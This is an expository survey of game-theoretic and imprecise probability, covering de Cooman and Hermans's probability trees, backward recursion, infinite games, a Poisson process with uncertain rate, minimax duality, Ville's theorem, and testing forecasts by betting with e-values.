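Going from the game to the tree requires a small change to Forecaster's prices. Shafer and Vovk's coherence allows Forecaster to give away a ticket on an event that may happen, because Skeptic gains nothing if it doesn't. Walley's first axiom rules this out, since Forecaster might lose and could never gain. De Cooman and Hermans instead let her charge any positive amount, however small, so the upper price of the ticket is still 0.

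Each theory can now borrow theorems from the other. De Cooman and Hermans adapt an argument of Shafer and Vovk to show that a coherent Forecaster must be nearly certain that her bets won't lose much on average. If she makes N bets and the result of each can vary by at most B, her lower probability for an average gain of −e or better is at least

1 − exp(−Ne²/(4B²)).

Suppose she sells one mismatch ticket at 0.1 on each of 10,000 pairs, and we treat each pair as a single move. Her upper probability that more than 15 per cent of the pairs are mismatches must then be at most e^−6.25, or about 0.002. The reinvesting strategy in the previous section implies the same bound.

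### Cuts and the three-colour urn

A cut is a set of nodes such that every path goes through exactly one of them. The nodes where the first pair ends form a cut. Another cut consists of the nodes where Reality has just produced the first mismatch and the ends of all paths without a mismatch.

Suppose that for each node of a cut, Forecaster accepts a gamble f on condition that Reality gets to that node. If the cut has finitely many nodes, she must also accept f unconditionally, because the conditional gambles add up to f. If Reality may announce any whole number, the cut can have infinitely many nodes, and the combination axiom covers only finite sums. Skeptic has no such limit, since his strategy contains a bet for every node. To make the two theories match, de Cooman and Hermans add an axiom called cut conglomerability, which requires Forecaster to accept f in the infinite case too.

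People disagree about how much of this to require. Walley required it for every partition of the possible outcomes, while de Finetti and Williams did not require it at all. De Cooman and Hermans require it only for cuts, because Forecaster will want to price gambles only conditional on Reality reaching a node, and a set of nodes covers every path exactly once only if it is a cut.

In addition, a rule that holds for cuts can fail for other divisions. On a tree, the lower price of a payoff today equals the lower price today of whatever its lower price will be at a cut. De Cooman and Hermans give an example where this fails. An urn contains red, green and blue balls, and Forecaster will pay up to 1/4 for a ticket on each colour. Her lower price for any payoff that depends on the colour of the next ball is then

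3/4 × (average of the three payoffs) + 1/4 × (smallest payoff).

For a ticket on green, this comes to 1/4.

Now a colour-blind person looks at the ball and reports only whether it is blue. If it is, green has lower probability 0. If it isn't, consider a bet that buys the ticket on green for α and is called off if the ball is blue. It pays 1 − α on green, −α on red and 0 on blue, so its lower price is

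(1 − 2α)/4 − α/4 = (1 − 3α)/4.

Forecaster accepts the bet for any α up to 1/3, so the lower probability of green given that the ball is not blue is 1/3. Before the report, the price she will put on green is an uncertain payoff, worth 1/3 if the ball is red or green and 0 if it is blue. The average of these payoffs is 2/9 and the smallest is 0, so the lower price is 3/4 × 2/9 = 1/6. Pricing green in two stages reduces its lower probability from 1/4 to 1/6.

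The loss occurs because the two stages assume different worst cases. The figure of 1/3 is correct if half the balls are red and a quarter are green. The lower probability that the ball is not blue is 1/2, which is correct if half the balls are blue. Multiplying gives 1/6, but the two cases can't both hold, because an urn that is half red and half blue has no green balls.

The tree for this urn has one node with three branches and no node for "not blue", so the division into blue and not blue is not a cut. We could draw a new tree in which Reality first decides whether the ball is blue and then, if it is not, chooses between red and green. If Forecaster used the lower probabilities just found as her local beliefs, the new tree would give green a lower probability of 1/6. But she would have dropped her offer to pay 1/4 for green outright, which concerns both moves at once. Every belief in an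 imprecise probability tree concerns a single move, so there are no such offers to lose.

### Working backwards

The rule for cuts lets us calculate prices by working backward through the tree. We write the payoff at the end of each path. At each point just before a last move, we replace the possible next values with their local price, and we repeat this until we reach the start.

Suppose a payoff in the two-sided game is worth h after a mismatch and l after a match. In the middle of a pair, its upper price is the larger of 0.1h + 0.9l and 0.05h + 0.95l, and its lower price is the smaller. Before the first bit of a pair, Forecaster offers nothing, so the upper price is the larger of the two values that may follow and the lower price is the smaller.

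Take the ticket that pays 1 if exactly one of the next two pairs is a mismatch. If the first pair was a mismatch, the ticket pays on a match in the second pair, so it has upper price 0.95 and lower price 0.9. If the first pair was a match, the ticket pays on a mismatch, and its prices are 0.1 and 0.05. The first bit of the second pair makes no difference to these values. In the middle of the first pair we then have

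upper price = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.185,

lower price = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925.

The first bit makes no difference either, so these are also the prices at the start, as in the earlier table. If the probability of a mismatch had to be the same for both pairs, the answers would range only from 0.095 to 0.18. The tree gives a wider range because the probability may change after the first pair.

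The first bit matters for other events, such as "the second bit of the pair is 1". This event has lower and upper probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95 after a first bit of 1, and 0.05 and 0.1 after a first bit of 0. Before the pair begins, its lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest of these numbers, 0.05 and 0.95.

We started with a ticket that pays 1 or 0, but after one step the recursion has to price payoffs such as "0.95 after a mismatch and 0.1 after a match". De Cooman and Hermans therefore work with prices for all payoffs, not only with probabilities of events. If a move has three or more possible results, the upper and lower probabilities of events generally do not determine the other prices.

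For two pairs, the recursion takes 15 small calculations, one for each node where Reality has a move. The alternative is to list every extreme complete forecast that fits the prices and take the largest and smallest answers. Each node has two extreme possibilities, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 such forecasts.

The recursion saves much more work if local beliefs depend on only a small part of the history. In a Markov chain, they depend only on the current state. De Cooman and Hermans show that the work of the recursion then grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the work of listing extreme forecasts typically grows exponentially. For an event about the number of mismatches in 100 pairs, we need to know only how many there have been so far, so 5,050 calculations are enough for a tree with more than 10^60 paths. We get the same saving with sets of distributions if we choose the worst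 distribution at each node and work backwards.

### Games that never end

The correspondence theorem needs a limit on the number of moves. Without one, Shafer and Vovk's lower prices can be higher than Walley's axioms require, and their upper prices can be lower.

In the stricter version of the paired bits, the second bit always copies the first and mismatch tickets cost nothing. Skeptic can take a free mismatch ticket on every pair and will have 1 as soon as a mismatch occurs, so the upper probability that a mismatch ever happens is 0. But Walley's axioms allow only finitely many bets to be combined at a time. A mismatch may still come after any finite collection of bets has ended, so the axioms allow this upper probability to be 1, even though a mismatch in the first n pairs has upper probability 0 for every n.

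T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman (2020), in *A Particular Upper Expectation as Global Belief Model*, give a similar example and propose different axioms for such games. They assume that each step has finitely many possible results, and they impose five conditions on the upper price:

1. For a payoff that depends only on the next step, it equals the local upper price.
2. At any node, it depends only on what the payoff is worth on paths through that node.
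3. The upper price today is at most the upper price today of the upper price after the next step.
4. If one payoff is never larger than another, its upper price is not higher.
5. Suppose a sequence of payoffs approaches a payoff f, each payoff in the sequence depends on finitely many steps, and none falls below some common floor. Then the upper price of f is not above the level to which the upper prices in the sequence keep returning.

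In the copying example, the payoffs "a mismatch by pair n" all have upper price 0 and approach "a mismatch ever", so the fifth condition forces the upper probability of "a mismatch ever" to be 0. T'Joens and colleagues prove that there is a highest, and therefore most cautious, upper price satisfying all five conditions. It equals a version of Shafer and Vovk's upper price, so one can derive that version from the conditions without mentioning a game.

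The fifth condition has a weaker justification than Walley's four axioms. A payoff that depends on infinitely many steps can never be paid out, so no one can lose money by pricing it badly. T'Joens and colleagues therefore give a betting meaning only to payoffs that depend on finitely many steps and treat the others as idealizations of very long games. Continuity keeps the idealized price from being higher than the prices in those games.

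In a companion paper, *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (2020), T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman show that at a single node Shafer and Vovk's conditions on upper prices amount to Walley's coherence plus continuity for rising sequences of payoffs. They also prove that upper prices for the whole game are continuous for rising sequences, and for falling sequences in which each payoff depends on only finitely many steps.

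These results extend the backward recursion to open-ended questions, such as how many pairs it takes to get the first mismatch. In the two-sided game, stopping the count at n pairs and working backwards gives an upper price of 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) and a lower price of 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which approach 20 and 10 as n grows. In the original game, where Skeptic can only buy the mismatch ticket, the lower price is still 10 but the upper price is infinite, because a mismatch need never occur.

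### A Poisson process with an uncertain rate

*Allowing for Imprecision in the Game-theoretic Characterisation of the Poisson Process* (Erreygers, 2026) extends the approach to continuous time. A Poisson process counts events that occur at a steady average rate and independently of the past, such as calls arriving at a telephone exchange. Vovk described this process in 1993 as a game in which Forecaster names a rate and Skeptic may, at any moment, buy or sell a ticket that pays the number of events in the period ahead. The ticket costs the rate times the length of the period. In Erreygers's version, Forecaster names two rates, and Skeptic buys at the higher and sells at the lower.

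Suppose the lower and upper rates are 2 and 3 calls an hour. Erreygers proves that the lower and upper prices of the number of calls in a fixed period are these rates multiplied by the length of the period, so for two hours they are 4 and 6. The waiting time until the next call has a lower price of 20 minutes and an upper price of 30 minutes, whatever has happened so far. These are the reciprocals of the two rates, just as 10 and 20 pairs are the reciprocals of 0.1 and 0.05.

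For other payoffs that depend on the number of calls at a given time, we can approximate the upper price with the same recursion. We divide the period into short slices, assume at most one call in each, and work backwards. The probability of a call in a slice is the rate times the length of the slice, and in each slice we use whichever of the two rates gives the higher value. As the slices shrink, the result approaches the upper price. Several earlier constructions of a Poisson process with an uncertain rate, which do not use betting games, lead to essentially the same differential equation as this limit.

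The probability of exactly one call in the next hour is about 0.271 at a constant rate of 2 calls per hour, and lower at any higher constant rate up to 3. The upper probability is about 0.296. It is reached when the rate stays at 2 for the first 36 minutes, rises to 3 if no call has come by then, and returns to 2 as soon as one does.

Erreygers leaves open whether upper prices in this game are continuous when payoffs approach a limit. There is therefore no general method yet for pricing payoffs that depend on the whole future of the process, although the waiting time can be priced exactly.

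### What the prices commit Forecaster to

The same numbers can be interpreted in different ways. In the earlier example of 100 pairs with 30 mismatches, Forecaster has lost 20 units if she sold one ticket at 0.1 on each pair. On Walley's account her beliefs were still coherent, because coherence only requires that her bets fit together. Shafer and Vovk would apply Cournot's principle, the rule that probability connects to the world by predicting that a named event of very small probability will not happen. Since Skeptic could have multiplied his capital by more than 140,000, they would conclude that the price was wrong.

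De Cooman and Hermans regard their theorem as a way to bring beliefs into the betting game. Shafer and Vovk leave open how Forecaster arrives at her prices, and the theorem lets her derive them from the gambles she accepts. But if Forecaster is a market or a physical theory, there may be no person who has committed to accepting gambles at those prices.

The meaning of conditional prices is also disputed. Suppose the 50th mismatch ticket will cost 0.1 if the first 49 pairs go a certain way. On the contingent reading, Forecaster agrees today to sell the ticket at 0.1, and the sale is cancelled if the pairs go differently. On the updating reading, 0.1 is the price she would set today if she learned only that the pairs had gone this way. On the dynamic reading, it is the price she will actually charge once the pairs have gone this way.

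Walley's Updating Principle equates the contingent price with the updating price. De Cooman and Hermans accept it and build their tree on these two prices, both of which are present commitments. They consider it far from obvious that the dynamic price should be related to either. By their account, Shafer, Peter Gillett and Richard Scherl interpreted lower previsions by asking whether a person believes she can make a lot of money at the stated prices, argued that contingent and dynamic prices agree in certain cases, and claimed that this justified Walley's principle. De Cooman and Hermans reply that the three seem to have confused the updating price with the dynamic one.

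Forecaster's present and later prices should agree if she already knows what she will pay later. Suppose she knew today that she would pay 0.3 for the 50th ticket if the earlier pairs went a particular way, but would sell it now for 0.1 on the same condition. Skeptic could buy it now and sell it back to her later, gaining 0.2 if the pairs went that way and losing nothing otherwise. Usually she doesn't know her later prices. By the 50th pair she may have heard that a storm has damaged the telegraph line, which a tree that records only bits leaves out. So whether the prices should agree depends largely on whether the tree includes everything she might learn.

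The correspondence covers only forecasters who can fill in the tree in advance. A weather forecaster who works out a probability of rain each evening cannot do this, so the theorem gives her no lower prevision for the number of rainy days in a year.

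## When do upper prices equal worst-case probabilities over a set of measures?

We have described the paired-bits forecast both as a price for the mismatch ticket and as a set of probability measures. For two pairs, both descriptions give the same upper prices, because working backwards through the tree amounts to choosing the worst distribution at each node. It is less clear whether they agree when a round can have infinitely many outcomes or the game never ends. Where they agree, any worst-case probability we calculate from the measures is also the cost of a hedge.

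### Measures under which no bet is profitable

A probability measure on the whole course of the game is consistent with Forecaster's prices if, after every history outside a set of probability 0, none of the bets she then offers has a positive expected gain for Skeptic. A ticket's expected payoff must therefore equal its price if Skeptic can both buy and sell it at that price, and be at most its price if he can only buy.

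In the two-sided paired-bits game, the consistent measures are therefore those that give a mismatch a probability between 0.05 and 0.1 after every history. In the game behind the law of large numbers, where a ticket paying the next outcome costs 0, they are the measures under which the next outcome always has expected value 0 given the past. The outcomes need not be independent.

Suppose that Skeptic can turn a starting capital of a into at least X, whatever happens. Under a consistent measure his expected gain is never positive, so his expected final capital is at most a, and neither is the expected value of X any higher. This is true of every consistent measure and every a that is enough for a hedge, so

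highest expected value of X under a consistent measure ≤ U(X).

In a game that never ends, the argument also requires a lower bound on Skeptic's capital. Frongillo (2025), in *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, gives an example with a fair coin. Skeptic bets 1 on heads at every toss until he is 1 ahead, then stops. He gets 1 ahead with probability 1, so his expected gain is 1 even though every bet is fair. A lower bound rules out this strategy because his debt can become arbitrarily large before he gets ahead.

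The upper price of a payoff often equals its highest expected value over the consistent measures. Take a single round in which y lies between −1 and 1 and a ticket paying y costs 0, and consider the payoff y³. A Skeptic who starts with 1/4 and buys three quarters of a ticket ends with 1/4 + 3y/4, which is at least y³ on the whole interval, so no consistent measure can give y³ an expected value above 1/4. Now let y be 1 with probability 1/3 and −1/2 with probability 2/3. This measure is consistent because the expected value of y is 0, and it gives y³ an expected value of 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4. No hedge can therefore cost less than 1/4, so the upper price and the highest expected value are both 1/4.

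### Ville's theorem

Only one measure, P, is consistent with a complete forecast. For this case, Jean Ville proved in 1939 that an event has probability 0 under P exactly when Skeptic can bet at P's prices so that his capital starts at 1, never falls below 0 and tends to infinity if the event happens. More generally, if an event has probability p, Skeptic can multiply his capital by a factor as close as he likes to 1/p when it happens, but he can't guarantee a factor larger than 1/p.

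Skeptic keeps the capital equal to the event's current probability divided by its initial probability. If the event is that a fair coin lands heads twice, the capital goes from 1 to 2 to 4 when both heads occur. P's prices always allow this, because the event's current probability is the average, under P, of its probabilities after the next outcome.

For an event of probability 0, Skeptic chooses a series of wider events that contain it, with probabilities of at most 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. Each is chosen so that, if it happens, this can be confirmed after finitely many rounds. He bets 1/2 of his capital on the first, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, and the bets return at least 2, 4, 8 and so on if they win. If the original event happens, he wins all of them.

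The other direction follows from Ville's inequality. Under P, the probability that a starting capital of 1 ever grows to C is at most 1/C, so the probability of becoming infinitely rich is 0. According to *Prequential probability* (Vovk, 2009), Ville proved the result for events of probability 0, and Shafer and Vovk extended it to all probabilities in their 2001 book.

A partial forecast is consistent with many measures. Ville's strategy depends on knowing which one to use, so Skeptic needs a single strategy that works against all of them.

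### Who moves first

Frongillo treats hedging as a zero-sum game between Gambler and World, who correspond to Skeptic and Reality. Skeptic chooses a betting strategy, and Reality chooses a probability measure for the outcomes. Skeptic pays Reality the expected value, under that measure, of X minus his betting gains, which is the amount his starting capital would have to cover.

If Skeptic has to commit himself first, Reality can pick the sequence of outcomes that is worst for him, and the least he can hold her to is U(X). If Reality commits herself first, Skeptic can choose his bets to suit her measure. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so

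highest expected value of X under a consistent measure ≤ value if Reality moves first ≤ value if Skeptic moves first = U(X).

The first inequality holds because Reality can always choose a consistent measure, which leaves Skeptic with no expected gain. It becomes an equality if X is bounded above and Skeptic can scale his bets freely. If Reality then chooses an inconsistent measure, some bet has a positive expected gain, and Skeptic can scale it up until Reality's expected payoff is as low as he likes. The remaining question is whether it matters who moves first. When the order doesn't matter, game theorists say that minimax duality holds.

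In the puzzle of 1654, for example, Pascal worked backwards to a price of $25 for Paul's position when Paul needs two more points and Peter needs one. Fermat imagined that they would play two more points in any case and got the same figure, because Paul wins the $100 in only one of the four equally likely results.

Both answers solve the same game, in which X is $100 if Paul wins both points and Skeptic can bet on each point at even odds:

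- If Skeptic moves first, he follows Pascal. He stakes $25 on Paul for the first point and, if Paul wins it, $50 on him for the second. He gains $75 if Paul wins both points and loses $25 otherwise. X minus his gains is $25 in every case, so Reality gets $25 whichever measure she chooses.
- If Reality moves first, she has to make both points fair, because Skeptic would bet heavily on any player she favoured. This is Fermat's measure. Skeptic's expected gain is then 0 whatever he does, and Reality gets a quarter of $100.

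The two solutions contain different information. If Paul instead received $50 for each of the two points he won, Fermat's measure would stay the same, but Skeptic would start with $50 and stake $25 on each point. Similarly, failures of the law of large numbers and of the law of the iterated logarithm both have probability 0 under every consistent measure, but Skeptic needs different bets to profit from them. Frongillo therefore regards the game-theoretic account as a refinement of the measure-theoretic one.

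### What has been proved

If each round has finitely many possible outcomes, the question is largely settled. A theorem in Shafer and Vovk's 2019 book establishes the equality even for games that never end, if the prices satisfy a continuity condition.

Vovk had earlier proved a version for yes-or-no outcomes in which nobody fixes the prices in advance. In each round Forecaster announces any probability she likes, and Skeptic may buy or sell at that price. A forecasting system is a rule that gives a probability for the next outcome after every sequence of earlier ones, so it is a complete forecast. Vovk shows that the upper probability of an event about the forecasts and outcomes, such as the average difference between them failing to converge to 0, equals the highest probability that any forecasting system gives it. The result covers all "analytic" events, which include every event of practical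 interest.

Vovk starts the proof with events that are decided within a fixed number of rounds. Working backwards, he chooses the forecast at each step that makes the event most probable, which yields a worst-case forecasting system. For limits of such events, he takes a limit of these systems, and he then uses a theorem of Gustave Choquet to extend the result to the remaining events.

This result applies to the weather forecaster who has no measure for the whole year. If Skeptic grows rich by betting at her prices, we can reject her forecasts directly. By Vovk's theorem, that is equivalent to rejecting every complete forecast that could have produced them. Vovk admits his forecasting systems are somewhat naive because they use only past outcomes, while a meteorologist also looks at temperatures and winds. He says the proof still works if the forecaster receives a signal with finitely many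 possible values before each forecast.

Frongillo allows infinitely many outcomes in a round but only finitely many rounds. He assumes that the bets in each round are combinations of finitely many basic bets, each with a limit on its losses, and that every outcome has a positive probability under some consistent measure. For bounded payoffs, the upper price then equals the highest expected value under a consistent measure. His paper is marked as work in progress and likely to contain mistakes, so its new theorems are provisional.

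The proof uses Pascal's method of working backwards. It shows that the order of moves makes no difference in the last round, then in the last two, and so on. The main difficulty is that even when a payoff is well behaved, its worst-case value after each history can vary with the history too irregularly for the usual theory of integration. Frongillo handles this with a wider class of functions that researchers in control theory and finance already use.

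With this theorem, one can turn a classical inequality into a statement about betting without constructing the bets. Suppose that Skeptic can buy tickets paying y for a price of 0, with y between −1 and 1. Frongillo derives from the classical Azuma–Hoeffding inequality that the sum of T outcomes reaches s with upper probability at most

exp(−s²/(2T)).

For 10,000 rounds and a sum of 500, this is e^−12.5, or about 4 in a million. The reinvesting strategy described earlier guaranteed only a bound of about 2 in a thousand. Shafer and Vovk had already found a strategy that achieves the stronger bound. Frongillo also derives a version for sums of matrices, but says it isn't immediately clear what the bets would be.

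Limit theorems don't always carry over in this way. In a standard form of the central limit theorem, the distribution of the sum approaches the normal distribution under each measure, but possibly more slowly under some than others. After any given number of rounds, the upper price depends on the worst measure. Frongillo therefore needs extra restrictions on the size of the outcomes, so that the speed of convergence is the same for all consistent measures.

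### Outcomes too small to bet on

Upper probability and worst-case probability can differ even in a single round. Let y lie between 0 and 1, and let Skeptic buy or sell tickets paying y at a price of 0. The only consistent measure gives y = 0 probability 1, so the worst-case probability of y > 0 is 0, but its upper probability is 1. However many tickets Skeptic buys or sells, Reality can choose a positive y so small that they pay almost nothing, so he must start with 1 to be sure of ending with at least 1 if y > 0.

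For any fixed threshold, such as y ≥ 0.001, a thousand free tickets are enough, and the upper probability is 0. The gap comes from countable additivity, the requirement that probabilities add up over infinitely many separate events. A finitely additive measure has to add up only over finitely many events, so it can give probability 1 to the event 0 < y < 1/n for every n at once. Under such a measure, the expected value of y is 0, which is consistent with the price, and the probability that y > 0 is 1, which equals the upper probability.

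Frongillo proves that if the game is coherent and Skeptic can scale and combine bets, the upper price of every bounded measurable payoff equals its highest expected value under a consistent finitely additive measure. Walley's theory has the same structure, since each coherent upper prevision corresponds to exactly one closed convex set of such measures, as T'Joens and colleagues note.

Another way to close the gap is to give Skeptic more bets, as Shafer and Vovk's condition on rising sequences of bets does in the example. Skeptic can get the payoff min(ny, 1) for free, and as n grows these payoffs rise towards a ticket that pays 1 whenever y > 0. The condition makes that ticket free too, so its upper price falls to 0.

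Shafer and Vovk's theorem can't be extended to infinitely many outcomes per round without some further assumption. Frongillo cites a construction by Freddy Delbaen in which the outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the prices satisfy all of Shafer and Vovk's conditions, but no countably additive measure is consistent with the prices.

### Games that never end

Neither general theorem covers the law of large numbers for outcomes between −1 and 1, because the law allows infinitely many outcomes in each of infinitely many rounds. The equality still holds, because Skeptic has an explicit strategy that gives a failure of the law an upper probability of 0, and the worst-case probability cannot be below 0.

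As of December 2025, there was no general theorem for such games. Frongillo conjectures that one exists, at least for events that do not depend on any finite number of rounds. If the game with tiny outcomes is repeated forever, the event that the first outcome is positive still has a worst-case probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. But the event that the average outcome fails to converge to 0 has a worst-case probability and an upper probability of 0.

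A related question is whether Skeptic can always turn a process that is a supermartingale under every consistent measure into actual bets. Such a process may break the betting rules on histories that have probability 0. With a single measure, Skeptic can hedge against those histories at no cost. With infinitely many measures, each may have different histories of probability 0, and nobody has shown in general that he can hedge against them all. The answer determines whether the tests of composite hypotheses in the next section are really betting strategies.

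### Switching between measures

Some sets of measures do not correspond to any round-by-round prices. Suppose an engineer believes that the telegraph line has the same mismatch rate r for every pair, regardless of past outcomes, but knows only that r is between 0.05 and 0.1. The probability of exactly one mismatch in two pairs is then 2r(1 − r), which is at most 0.18, whereas the recursion for the two-sided game gave 0.185.

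The higher figure comes from a measure that the engineer has ruled out. Under this measure, the mismatch rate is 0.1 in the first pair, and in the second pair it is 0.05 if the first was a mismatch and 0.1 if it was a match. Each rate agrees with one of the engineer's measures, but no single value of r gives both.

If Skeptic has only the tickets on single pairs, he can't hedge for less than 0.185. Starting with that amount, he buys 0.85 of a ticket on the first pair. If the first pair is a mismatch, he has 0.95 and sells one ticket on the second pair at 0.05. If it is a match, he has 0.10 left and spends it on one ticket on the second pair. He ends with 1 if there was exactly one mismatch and with 0 otherwise. The upper price equals the worst-case probability over the consistent measures, but the engineer's set is smaller.

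A set of measures can be the consistent set of some round-by-round prices only if we can switch between its members partway through the sequence. If P and Q are in the set, so is the measure that follows P for the first n rounds and then, after whichever histories we choose, switches to Q's conditional probabilities. This is because consistency is a separate requirement after each history, so if P meets the requirements up to round n and Q meets them afterwards, the combined measure meets them all. Versions of this condition are called stability under pasting and fork-convexity. Economists, who want a plan made in advance to remain the best one later, call it rectangularity.

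Adding mixtures of the engineer's measures, such as one that gives equal weight to r = 0.05 and r = 0.1, does not help. The probability of the event under a mixture is an average of its probabilities under the members, so it still can't exceed 0.18. A convex set of measures can therefore fail the pasting condition.

Over many pairs the difference becomes much larger. For every fixed r, the share of mismatches converges to r with probability 1. But a measure that alternates between rates of 0.05 and 0.1 in longer and longer blocks is also consistent with the prices, and under it the share never settles. So the event that the share fails to converge has probability 0 under each of the engineer's measures but upper probability 1 in the game. The difference also affects learning. After 1,000 pairs with 50 mismatches, the engineer will expect a rate close to 0.05, but the next ticket still costs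 0.1.

Prices for longer stretches of the game can express the engineer's belief. If Forecaster also sold a ticket on "exactly one mismatch in the first two pairs" for 0.18 at the start, the upper price would drop to 0.18. Frongillo shows that this works for any set of measures, whether or not it allows switching, if Skeptic can make every bet on the whole sequence that has no positive expected profit under any measure in the set. Let c be the highest expected value of a bounded payoff X over the set. Skeptic can then make the bet that pays X − c, and so can hedge X with capital c. But Forecaster would have to set prices at the outset for payoffs that depend on many rounds.

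## When is a partial probabilistic hypothesis refuted?

If Forecaster sells mismatch tickets at 0.1, no sequence of bits logically contradicts her. A thousand mismatches in a row would be astonishing at that price, but not impossible. To count any outcome against a probabilistic hypothesis, we need a rule that goes beyond logic, such as Cournot's principle, which Shafer and Vovk adapted to forecasts that price only some events.

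### From unlikely events to rich bettors

Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (1713) contains an early version of this idea. Bernoulli proved that in a long enough series of independent trials, the frequency of an event will very probably be close to its probability. He then treated "very probably" as "morally certain", meaning certain enough to act on, so that he could estimate a probability from an observed frequency.

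Augustin Cournot argued in 1843 that a heavy cone could in theory stand balanced on its tip, but that this is physically impossible because its probability is vanishingly small. Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*, thinks Cournot may have been the first to claim that probability theory gets its empirical meaning only by ruling out such events. Paul Lévy gave the clearest argument for this in 1925. He said that the notion of equally likely cases is enough for the mathematics, but that probabilities based on it alone are merely subjective. They acquire practical meaning once we treat very unlikely events as ones that will not happen. Émile Borel later called this principle the only law of chance.

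Kolmogorov listed Cournot's principle as principle B in his rules for applying probability, next to a rule about frequencies. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Borel and Lévy used only principle B. Maurice Fréchet gave Cournot's principle its name in 1949 and separated two forms of it. Under the strong form, an unlikely event singled out before a trial will not happen on that trial. Under the weak form, which Fréchet preferred, unlikely events happen rarely in repeated trials. Shafer objects that the weak form implies only that frequencies are usually close to probabilities. Anyone who estimates a probability from one particular series needs the strong form to assume that the series is not an exception.

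Ville recast the principle in 1939. By his theorem, an event of small probability corresponds to a strategy that multiplies a bettor's capital if the event happens, so we can replace "the unlikely event will not happen" with "the bettor will not get rich without risking bankruptcy". *The Game-Theoretic Framework for Probability* (Shafer, 2006) describes this as a second concept of fairness, which Ville added to Pascal's. Pascal's concept, that nobody can make money for sure, restricts the prices before anything has happened, while Ville's can fail only when the outcomes come in. Ville's concept needs only prices and someone who bets at them, not a probability measure, so it applies unchanged to partial forecasts.

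### What a partial forecast predicts

In Shafer and Vovk's version, a forecast predicts an event if its lower probability is close to 1 and we have singled it out in advance. If the event then does not happen, a known strategy has multiplied Skeptic's capital by a large factor, and that factor measures how strongly the forecast is discredited.

Suppose mismatch tickets for 10,000 pairs of bits are on sale at 0.1 each. The event that at most 15 per cent of the pairs are mismatches has lower probability of at least 0.998, so the forecast predicts it. The event that at least 5 per cent are mismatches has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1, so the forecast predicts neither it nor its opposite. If instead each pair were independently a mismatch with probability exactly 0.1, both events would have probability close to 1 by the law of large numbers.

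A price can be tested even if no real bookmaker offers it. Shafer and Vovk (2002), in *On a Review by V. N. Tutubalin*, answer a reviewer who thought that the betting framework fits only cases where money changes hands. They imagine a weather forecaster who tells her listeners that she has no time to bet, but that if she did, they couldn't make a lot of money from her. We can test this claim by letting any rule, computer program or rival expert bet imaginary money against her. She can also make a more modest claim, for example that nobody can beat her odds using only information from the National Weather Service. A test of that claim can use only that information.

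Observations can count against a person's lower and upper previsions as they count against a theory. Gillett, Scherl and Shafer (2003), in *A new understanding of subjective probability and its generalization*, take her prices to measure her uncertainty if she is convinced that no strategy for betting at those prices would make anyone very rich in the long run. She may be mistaken about that. Besides Walley's updating principle, they defend a weaker one for planning when she does not know exactly what new information may arrive.

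### Testing the price of a mismatch

Suppose mismatches occur at a rate of 0.3, independently from pair to pair, while Forecaster keeps selling tickets at 0.1. Skeptic suspects this and spends 2/9 of his capital on tickets for each pair. With a capital of 9, he pays 2 for 20 tickets. After a match he has 7 left, and after a mismatch he has 7 + 20 = 27. A mismatch therefore multiplies his capital by 3, and a match multiplies it by 7/9.

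These factors are 0.3/0.1 and 0.7/0.9, the probability of each result at the rate he suspects divided by its probability at Forecaster's price. If the rate is 0.3, the logarithm of his capital grows on average by

0.3 ln 3 + 0.7 ln(7/9) ≈ 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154 per pair,

and no other stake makes it grow faster. Since ln 20 is about 3.0 and ln 100 is about 4.6, his capital typically passes 20 after about 20 pairs and 100 after about 30. With 6 mismatches in 20 pairs, for example, he has 3⁶ × (7/9)¹⁴ ≈ 21.6.

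Luck still matters a lot in a sample this small. With 5 mismatches in 20 pairs he would have 5.6, and with 7 he would have 83. About 42 per cent of such runs have fewer than 6 mismatches, which leaves him below 20 after the twentieth pair, but he can keep betting.

If the price is right and mismatches occur at a rate of exactly 0.1, the average factor per pair is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so his expected gain is zero. He will usually lose, because the average logarithm of his capital falls by 0.116 per pair.

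A Skeptic can lose money even when the price is wrong. If the true rate is 0.15, the tickets are too cheap, but a Skeptic who stakes as if the rate were 0.3 bets too much and loses money in the long run. The table gives the typical number of pairs before Skeptic's capital passes 20.

| True mismatch rate | Stakes chosen for a rate of 0.3 | Stakes chosen for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | never, in the typical case | about 245 |
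| 0.2 | about 160 | about 67 |
| 0.3 | about 20 | about 20 |

Skeptic doesn't know the true rate, but he can split his capital equally among three accounts, one for each rate in the table. He will then always have at least a third of what he would have had by putting everything into the best one.

### Stopping at any time

Is it cheating if Skeptic stops as soon as his capital reaches 20? Ville's inequality allows it, because it holds for upper probabilities as well as under a single measure. If he starts with 1, then for any C

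upper probability that his capital ever reaches C ≤ 1/C.

If a bettor starts with 1 and never risks more than he has, the upper probability that his capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C. He could instead start with 1/C, divide all his bets by C and stop when he has 1. He would then end with 1 whenever the original capital would have reached C, so 1/C is enough to hedge that event. The event's probability is therefore at most 1/C under every measure consistent with the prices. If many people each started with 1 and tested a correct price separately, we should expect no more than about one in 20 of them ever to reach 20, even if they all went on forever.

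Many standard tests lack this protection because they assume that the number of observations is fixed in advance. Suppose someone checks after every observation whether the sum of the differences between outcomes and forecasts is more than two standard deviations from 0. By the law of the iterated logarithm, it eventually will be, even if all the forecasts are exactly right.

Skeptic has to name his target beforehand. If his capital rises to 20 and then falls to 3, he can claim 20 only if he had planned to stop at 20; otherwise he has 3.

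### E-values

An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Skeptic's capital when he stops is an e-value because, with his capital bounded below, his expected gain at the offered prices is never positive. If the hypothesis is composite, meaning it contains many measures, the expected value must be at most 1 under each of them.

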